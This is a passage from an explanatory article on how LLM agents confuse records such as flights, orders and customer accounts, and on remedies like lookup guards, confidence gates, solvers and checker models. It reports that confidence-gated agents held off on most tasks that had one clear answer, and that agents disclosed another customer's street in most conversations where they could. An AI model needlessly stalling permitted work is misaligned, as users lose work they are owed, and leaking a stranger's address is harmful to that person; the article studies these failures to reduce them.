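| F2113 at $96 (the outbound flight) | Missed | Caught | Caught |
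| F2210 at $96 (another flight's price) | Missed | Missed | Caught |
| F2204 at $131 (a real flight, but not the cheapest) | Missed | Missed | Missed |

The plan is consistent with the data, since F2204 flies from Austin to Denver for $131 and the round trip costs $227. But F2204 isn't the cheapest return flight, because F2210 costs $22 less. Code could catch this error too by sorting the return flights by price, because "cheapest" is a rule it can apply to the records. It couldn't check a preference the user never mentioned. An agent that searched the wrong weekend would also pass unless the harness compared the dates with the user's request.

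The lookup works just as well if the agent never searched for return flights, because F2113 still has no matching record. But it needs the plan as separate fields. If another model has to extract them from prose, as in TravelPlanner's scoring, that model can introduce its own mix-ups.

Lin and colleagues used a similar table of facts to score agents after each run, on 570 interactive cases such as refunds and smart-home commands. In tasks with one correct action, agents made 37 to 67% of their attempts before gathering all the required facts. When they had the facts, they succeeded 93 to 100% of the time in nine of ten combinations of model and harness, and 83% in the tenth. In those nine combinations, mix-ups could therefore have caused failure in at most 7% of the attempts made with all the facts. A check before each action would more often stop an agent that hadn't read the record at all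 than one that had mixed up records.

### A guard for orders and items

Zhao and colleagues at Airbnb found that an agent paired an item with the wrong order in 8% of retail runs, and they describe a guard against this mistake. The guard uses the results of the agent's earlier order lookups to map each order to its items. When the agent tries to change an order, the guard checks the items in the call against the map. If an item belongs to a different order, the guard blocks the call and returns an error that names the item and its correct order.

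A program called PRISM produced this guard automatically. It used one language model to sort failed runs by cause and propose changes to the harness, then tested the changes on separate tasks. The changes could be to the instructions or to the code that handles tool calls. These are the average gains for agents running on GPT-5.4 mini, in the study published in September 2026:

| Benchmark | Success with the original harness | Gain |
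|---|---|---|
| BFCL (function calls) | 51.0% | 14.2 points |
| τ²-Retail | 18.2% | 14.9 points |
| τ²-Telecom | 6.1% | 10.1 points |

On the last two benchmarks, a task counts as a success only if the agent completes it in all four attempts.

None of these figures isolates the guard's effect. The changes for retail also included an instruction to look up a customer's orders when the customer doesn't know the order number. The telecom tasks had no guard, and the main change there was a checklist in the prompt. The nearest comparison is a version of PRISM that could change only the instructions. It gained 1.8 points on the retail tasks instead of 14.9. That suggests the code around the tools helped, but the margins of error overlap, and the code did more than match items to orders.

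Badly chosen code can also do harm. PRISM's code was limited to correcting a malformed value, blocking a call with an error, or requiring an earlier step first. When Zhao and colleagues removed those limits, the average retail gain fell to 4.7 points, and the weakest batch of runs did worse than the original harness.

The guard's map covers only orders the agent has looked up. The guard also accepts an item correctly paired with its order if the customer meant a different one.

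Other systems check actions in similar ways:

- *Reason Less, Verify More* (2026) put read-only checks before each change to an airline booking, for example to confirm that the agent had read the record first. They prevented a meaningful share of the cases in which the agent left the database in the wrong state without any error message.
- *NOMOS* (2026) takes its facts only from tool results and the user's messages, never from the agent's own claims. Otherwise, an agent that had noted F2113 as the return flight could supply the evidence for its own mistake.
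- *StateMirror* (2026) compares a coding agent's next action with the actual state of the computer, such as whether a file exists. It lets the action through when the check is inconclusive, which avoids false alarms but misses some errors.

### When the request fits several records

A lookup can confirm that someone named Alex exists, but not that the user meant that person. Babu and Indukuri tested ways of dealing with this problem in 60 tasks involving emails, calendars, documents, customer accounts and issue trackers. They ran each task with every combination of five models and six methods, for 1,800 runs.

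In four of the methods, the agent had to act. One gave it the request and all the tools, two first narrowed down the tools, and one retrieved a list of candidate records. The other two methods allowed it to ask the user or hold off. Under the "confidence gate", the agent acted only if the best candidate matched well enough and was clearly better than the second-best. The strictest method also required it to record the evidence for its choice, such as an email address or a date.

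| Method | Correct action | Wrong target | No action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act directly | 74.0% | 26.0% | 0% |
| Keep tools related to the request | 75.0% | 24.0% | 1.0% |
| Keep tools needed for the next step | 74.3% | 25.7% | 0% |
| Retrieve candidate records | 74.0% | 26.0% | 0% |
| Confidence gate | 31.7% | 0% | 68.3% |
| Gate with recorded evidence | 26.0% | 0% | 74.0% |

No agent chose the wrong tool under any method. The gates eliminated actions on the wrong target, but they also greatly reduced the number of correct actions. Out of 300 runs, the confidence gate led to 78 fewer wrong actions and 127 fewer correct ones than acting directly.

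Most of the pauses weren't necessary. Judging by the scores, only five of the 60 tasks were truly ambiguous, and they account for 25 of the 205 runs in which the confidence gate paused the agent. In the other 180, the data contained a single right answer. Babu and Indukuri report no unnecessary questions, but they counted a question as unnecessary only if the task had just one plausible candidate.

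The researchers implemented the gates with prompts rather than separate software, so the same model that might pick the wrong record also judged how sure it was. The other methods required the model to act, so some of the difference comes from the gates allowing it to ask.

Most of the errors came from unclear requests. When agents acted directly, 65 of the 78 wrong actions were on the five ambiguous tasks and eight tasks that depended on time, such as rescheduling the right launch event. All five models got all eight time-dependent tasks wrong, which suggests a problem with how the tasks identified the event more than random mix-ups. The remaining 13 errors involved shared names or references across several systems. No method produced errors on tasks with near-duplicate records.

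Each task was also a single decision, and the study didn't test the effect of a long context. The study therefore supports asking the user when a request fits several records, but it is weak evidence that a gate would help an agent find the cheapest of sixty flights, where only one answer is right.

A check inside the search tool can be less disruptive. In *What LLM Agents See and What Users Say*, Zhao and colleagues changed the customer search in τ-bench to request a street address when two customers shared a name and postcode, and to return an account only if the street matched. Agents completed 66.5% of conversations, compared with 66.0% when only one customer had that name and postcode. They never changed the wrong account, but this was guaranteed because the simulated customer knew the street and gave it truthfully.

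Another version listed both customers with their house numbers partly hidden. Agents then changed the wrong account in only 0.9% of conversations, but they told the customer the other person's street in 64% of the conversations where this was possible. The question must also have an answer that can distinguish the records. The two newest models made 14 changes after questioning whether they had the right account. Ten of those changes followed an answer that couldn't identify the account, and none followed an answer that did.

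### Letting a solver choose the records

A check rejects bad choices, but the model still has to make better ones. In *Large Language Models Can Solve Real-World Planning Rigorously with Formal Verification Tools* (Hao, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), the choice is made by a solver, a program that searches for a combination of values that satisfies a set of rules. The model translates the user's request into steps and the steps into code, which fetches the records and passes them to the solver with the rules.

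For the Denver trip, the solver would have to choose an outbound flight *i* and a return flight *j* such that:

price(*i*) + price(*j*) ≤ 200

Flight *i* has to come from the Denver to Austin list and *j* from the Austin to Denver list, so F2113 can't be the return flight. The cheapest of the nine possible pairs costs $205, so the solver would report that the budget can't be met.

Hao and colleagues tested this method on TravelPlanner. These are the results for the 1,000 test requests:

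| Planner | Delivered a plan | Plan passed every test |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 choosing records itself, data supplied | 100% | 4.4% |
| Claude 3 Opus with solver | 95.4% | 93.9% |
| GPT-4 with solver | 91.5% | 90.2% |
| Mistral Large with solver | 69.9% | 67.8% |

Without a solver, OpenAI's o1-preview, a stronger reasoning model, passed only 10.0% of 180 other requests. Hao and colleagues also cite results for LLM-Modulo, in which outside critics check a model's plans. LLM-Modulo reached 20% with GPT-4-Turbo and 65% with o1-preview. Checks can therefore help a lot, but these models still often failed to find a valid plan.

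Most plans without a solver failed on budgets or other requirements, so the rise from 4.4% to over 90% doesn't measure mix-ups. The gap between the last two columns is more informative. With the solver, only 1.3 to 2.1% of requests ended in a faulty plan, and most other failures produced no plan at all, which is much easier to notice than a wrong flight. By contrast, about 24% of GPT-4-Turbo's plans in the original study failed the "Within Sandbox" test alone.

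The model could still mix up records in the last step, when it turns the solver's output into ordinary language. Code could do that step instead by filling in a template. Errors in the database can also carry over into the plan.

The method also takes preparation. Hao and colleagues wrote three detailed examples, plus code for almost every kind of step in them. When another model reworded these prompts, GPT-4's pass rate on the 180 requests fell from 93.3% to 86.7%. The solver usually took under a minute, but 1.3% of all requests exceeded its 30-minute limit.

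When no plan is possible, the solver identifies the rules that conflict, and the model suggests a change to the request. In tests on 39 impossible Christmas trips, this led to a workable plan for 81.6% of requests, on average across simulated users with different preferences. Without the solver, the figure was 25.2%, although the model had only one attempt instead of up to 20.

Later planners leave less work to the model. In *Replan, Repair, or Edit?* (2026), the model only extracts the user's requirements, and fixed code passes them to the solver. This avoids errors in code written by the model, but *CRAFT* (2026) notes that such systems can handle only a fixed set of constraints.

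A solver can also satisfy all its rules and still return a poor plan. *LLMAP* (2025) tried the method on routes with optional stops, and the solver tended to return routes straight to the destination, because skipping the stops avoided breaking any rules. A travel planner could similarly return a cheap, valid trip that the traveler wouldn't enjoy.

### Short labels and cited records

Developers can also make records easier to refer to. Anthropic's *Writing effective tools for agents*, a guide from September 2025, advises against giving agents long random identifiers. Anthropic reports, without giving figures, that replacing them with meaningful names, or just numbering the records from zero, made Claude significantly more precise on retrieval tasks by reducing hallucinations. The harness can keep a list of the original identifiers and restore the right one before it calls a tool.

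Copying errors are harder to catch with plain numbers, though. A model that writes 5 instead of 4 has selected another real record, whereas a miscopied long random identifier probably matches nothing, so a lookup will catch it. A label such as "Austin–Denver F2210" is safer than a plain number because the harness can check the route as well. The label also gives the model a way to tell the records apart, which helped in the experiments with secret codes and repeated identifiers.

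Another option is to make the model cite its sources. *TRACER* (2026) has an agent name the tool call and the source text behind each sentence of its answer. A second model then checks that the call took place, that the text came from it and that the sentence follows from the text. Ordinary code could do the first two checks, which would catch an invented flight. They would miss F2113 on the return leg, because its record is real. Only the third check could catch that the record is for a flight from Denver to Austin.

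Citations would be more useful if the harness also copied the details from the cited record. In the 300-record test by Ghaffari and colleagues, GPT-4.1 made three errors but cited the right record each time, so copying would have corrected all three. It probably would not have corrected Claude Sonnet 4's errors, because that model seemed to pick the wrong record.

### A second model as checker

A second model can handle checks that are hard to write as code. In *Think Before You Act* (2026), code first compares each proposed change with earlier tool results. A second model then answers yes-or-no questions about the change, such as whether the user requested it. It flags a change only if it gives "yes" a probability of 5% or less, so it lets most doubtful cases through. Before the second model reads the tool results, the software adds notes about dates and ranks the values in lists, so the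 model doesn't have to find, for example, the lowest of sixty prices itself.

The logs of failed runs often contain evidence of the error that a checker could find. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, had a Claude model read the full logs of 95 failed runs from six multi-agent systems. In 72% of the runs, the log contained evidence against the error before the run failed, and in 88% of those cases no agent acted on it. At least one agent or tool detected a problem in 31% of runs, but no response removed the error.

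From reading logs, Wang and colleagues estimate that independent judges could catch most of these failures, but they did not test one. They also studied only failed runs, so their results don't show how often a judge would reject a correct plan. In the TravelPlanner experiment by Chen and colleagues, GPT-4-Turbo's first round of feedback on its own plans made a quarter of them worse.

A second model that reads the same list of sixty flights could make the same mix-up as the first. Its task would be easier if the harness gave it one leg of the plan and the record for that leg, but if the records are structured, code can make that comparison without a model.

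### What each remedy needs

The remedies differ in what a developer has to provide:

| Remedy | Structured records | Rules written for the task | Extra model calls | A user to ask |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lookup before acting, including the order guard | Yes | Which fields must match | Only to fix an error | No |
| Confidence gate | Helpful | Which targets each tool needs | Possibly | Yes |
| Street check in the search tool | Yes | Which field separates the records | For the extra question | Yes |
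| Solver | Yes | All requirements | To write the rules or code | Only if no plan fits |
| Short labels | A list is enough | No | No | No |
| Cited records | No | No | To check meaning | No |
| Second model | No | Questions to answer | Yes | No |

A flight-booking agent usually has structured records, so checking a detail with a lookup takes little compute and needs no extra model calls unless it finds an error. An agent that plans from travel blogs and forum posts has no structured records to check against. A model could extract a table from the text, but it might attach a detail to the wrong record, and every later check against the table would then miss the mistake.
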